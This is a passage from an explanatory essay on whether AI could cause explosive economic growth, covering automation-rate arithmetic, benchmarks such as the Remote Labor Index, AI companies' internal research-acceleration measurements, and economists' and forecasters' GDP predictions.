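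People may also prefer other people to provide some services, such as the arts, music and sports, as Jones suggests. The arithmetic is the same as for natural resources. If people insisted on human work for 5 percent of what they buy, unlimited machines could raise measured output at most 20-fold with σ at 1/2. In what economists call Baumol's cost disease, spending would shift towards the human services as everything else became cheap, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which those services improved.

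However, a shortage of human electricians would slow the expansion of factories in a way that a preference for human musicians would not. This is another reason the number of factories could grow faster than gross world product. Someone who cares about living standards might reasonably draw different conclusions from the same simulation than someone who cares about industrial or military power.

### How fast machines would have to take over human tasks

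Jones and Tonetti's equations can also show what automation rate explosive growth would require. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks. The same number of workers can now concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the output of each task by about 1 percent. There are also fewer bottlenecks, which adds another σ/(1 − σ) percent to total output. Together these effects add up to 1/(1 − σ) percent. If labour's share of output stays constant,

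growth of income per person = improvement in people's own work + automation rate / (1 − σ)

The next table assumes that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, as in the simulations.

| Elasticity σ | Automation rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% a year |
| 0.3 | 21% a year |
| 0.5 | 15% a year |
| 0.75 | 7% a year |

By comparison, the automation rate has been about 1.7 percent a year in American business since 1950 and about 4 percent in the computer industry. Explosive growth would therefore need automation roughly nine to fourteen times as fast as in the past if the elasticity σ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Unless σ is close to 1, its value matters less than one would expect from the debate about weak links. Most estimates of how easily capital can replace labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ.

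The main disagreement is about whether machines will take over the remaining human tasks gradually, as in the past, or nearly all within a few years because one kind of system can learn most of them. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they would be doing half of today's human tasks after about 41 years, compared with a little over three years at a rate of 21 percent. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation is close to the slower rate, and Bayesian Investor expects automation to be even faster than the higher one.

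The formula also assumes that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, and that firms can build enough machines for the tasks they automate. Aghion, Jones and Jones noted that automation spreads existing machines over more tasks, so each task has fewer of them until investment catches up. If half of all human tasks disappeared every three years, many workers would have to change occupations several times in a decade. Growth would probably be slower than the formula predicts as long as people still had to do the remaining tasks.

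## Measurements of how far AI now replaces labour and research

If the elasticity σ is between 0.3 and 0.5, explosive growth requires machines to take over 15 to 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Nobody measures that rate directly, but AI companies and outside researchers measure parts of it, and some of their figures have changed a great deal within a year.

### Freelance projects and robots

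*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, such as architectural designs, computer games and data analyses, most of them past work by freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own, receives the brief and files for each project. Evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

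In October 2025, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5 percent on the projects. By November 2026, the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had reached 41.3 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

Over those 13 months, the share of projects that AI failed fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. This is equivalent to AI taking over about 37 percent of the remaining projects each year, roughly twice the rate that explosive growth requires. But that requirement applies to all human work. Even if firms used AI wherever it passed, projects like these would have to make up about 40 percent of human tasks for the economy-wide rate to reach 15 percent.

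The index also leaves out the work most likely to become a bottleneck. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need physical labour, involve dealing with other people, or produce results that take time to judge. The final set covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work that the freelance platform Upwork lists.

A pass counts the same whether the project cost $200 or $10,000. Half the projects cost $200 or less, and these account for at most about a sixth of the total value. An agent that succeeded mainly at the cheap projects could therefore pass 41 percent of them all while doing a much smaller share of the work by value. Someone also has to check which projects the agent got right, and that takes some of the skill the client hoped to do without.

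Progress in controlling robots has been similarly fast. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. This suggests that general-purpose models can learn some physical skills without a separate breakthrough for each. But a simulated test doesn't measure how often a real robot breaks down or what it costs. Only about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025, so better software alone could not replace many manual workers.

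Employment figures don't yet clearly show how far AI is replacing workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A study of Danish data found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. These studies also predate the models that do best on the freelance projects.

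### Research inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

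These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so work that nobody would give to an agent doesn't count as a failure. Researchers may also have become better at choosing suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model came from people, but that agents had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

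Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers a broader range of work. It reports that Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

Even this figure doesn't show how much faster research goes, because the work that people still do may slow down the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks trying to measure the speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

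*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. That would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Readers can do little to check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

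AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. The best models gained 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and 14 points a year afterwards. This speed-up came well over a year before Claude led even 1 percent of Anthropic's research. The index then rose at a steady rate, whereas in a feedback loop each improvement in AI would speed up the next, so the pace would keep rising.

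Whether that happens depends partly on ψ, which sets how strongly discovery responds to the number of researchers. The available figures can't determine ψ, because nobody knows how many human researchers an agent is equivalent to. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each of these counted as a human workday, total research effort would be 6.7 times the human effort, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would imply a ψ of about 0.28.

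OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team, which makes the agents worth about two-thirds as much as the remaining team. Counted that way, the same speed-up implies a ψ of about 1. The calculation is crude because it combines figures from two companies, but it shows that the estimate of ψ depends heavily on how we count agents. In the earlier example with φ at −2.1 and land's share at a tenth, growth accelerates only if ψ is above 0.31, so it accelerates under this count but not under the earlier one.

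The same people would have given up only 30 percent of their computing power, according to EconoTimes. This suggests that computing power already limits their research more than the number of researchers does, as the theory of bottlenecks predicts.

### New mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test of whether machines can produce new ideas, because a proof requires no laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI published new results from an internal model on long-standing open problems in fields such as geometry and cryptography. These results show that AI can now make original discoveries at the frontier of a field, at least where researchers can state the problem precisely.

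Checking the results took more work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The release also included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Most research can't be checked this way. A computer can't confirm that a proposed drug is safe or that a new battery will last ten years, so in those fields many more ideas from AI could just lengthen the queue for experiments.

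We also can't tell from the results how strongly technology in general would respond to more AI researchers. To estimate that, we would need to know how many problems the model attempted, how much computing power it used, and whether twice as much computing power would have solved twice as many problems. In the growth models, an idea also counts only to the extent that it raises output, and a theorem may take decades to do that or may never do it.

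### From more agents to more output

In the models, machine workers multiply because their owners invest part of output in building more. Agent use inside OpenAI has recently grown much faster than any economy could grow through investment. OpenAI reports that median use among its research staff, measured by the text the agents produced, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, and 13 times as high among its legal staff. Emberson measures researchers' use at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

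By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day. If that doubled every month for another year, it would reach almost $10 million a day, so the trend can't last long. A company can quickly increase its use of agents by moving existing computers from other work or switching to more expensive models, but only up to a point. Sustained growth requires more chips, data centres and power stations, and AI revenue must eventually pay for them.

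Agents are also not yet cheap by the standards of the growth models. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 workdays gives about $420 for eight hours of agent time, whereas a person paid $30 an hour costs $240. The true average is probably higher than $420, because some researchers spend far more than the median. But an agent may get more done in eight hours than a person, list prices include the seller's profit, and prices are falling. For the same amount of text, Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

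AI has not yet visibly raised economic growth. In the figures used by Karger and colleagues, American GDP grew an average of 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025, close to its usual pace. According to Conversable Economist, earlier advances in computing did not speed up growth either, although an ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s.

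A growth loop could still be forming without yet showing in GDP, because something that grows very fast adds little to the total while it is small. If machines that build and improve more machines now produced 0.1 percent of output and doubled their output every year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent, total output would grow by about 3.1 percent in the first year.

| Years from now | Machines' share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
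|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 12% |
| 9 | 28% | 30% |

For the first three years, this economy would be indistinguishable from an ordinary one doing slightly better than usual. However, the example assumes that the value of the machines' output doubles along with its quantity. This did not happen with computers, whose share of business income fell as they became cheaper. For the loop to affect GDP, AI would have to keep taking on new kinds of work instead of producing more of the same.

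Weak GDP growth can't refute the idea of a hidden loop for several years, but other evidence could do so sooner. If companies used many times more agents while their models improved no faster than before, that would mean additional machine researchers contribute little. The Rundown AI reports an elevenfold increase in how long agents run at OpenAI, but much of that activity could be wasted. A falling share of spending on AI, even as its abilities improved, would also count against the idea. If agents passed nearly all the freelance projects but clients went on hiring about as many freelancers, that would suggest that the index leaves out the part of the work that matters most.

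### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public to forecast US GDP growth. Each participant predicted average annual growth over the five years ending in 2030 and the five years ending in 2050. They made one set of forecasts based on everything they expected to happen and another assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the median forecasts.

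| Group | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI progress | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average. Even in this scenario, the median economist saw only a 10 percent chance that growth in the years before 2050 would exceed 7 percent, a rate far below explosive growth.

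The forecasts are so low partly because of how the scenario is worded. It describes what AI can do, and participants were reminded that regulation or social norms could delay its use. An ability counted as achieved if AI matched people's present cost and reliability, whereas explosive growth with fixed technology requires machines much cheaper than people. But the scenario also has AI researchers completing years of work in months or days, which should soon make the machines cheaper. Participants who expected growth of 3.5 percent must therefore have thought other obstacles would matter a great deal. They mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies.

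These forecasts may already be out of date in their assumptions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Correcting this error would not change the growth forecasts much, because the economists predicted only 3.5 percent growth even if AI progressed rapidly. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and we can't tell who is right from 18 months of AI progress.

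Forecasts of automation also vary widely, partly because they concern different milestones. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They moved their forecast forward largely because of METR's estimate, so the new date depends on the same uncertain judgement about how much of the speed-up AI caused. An AI company could have superhuman AI researchers while people still did most of the physical work in the economy.
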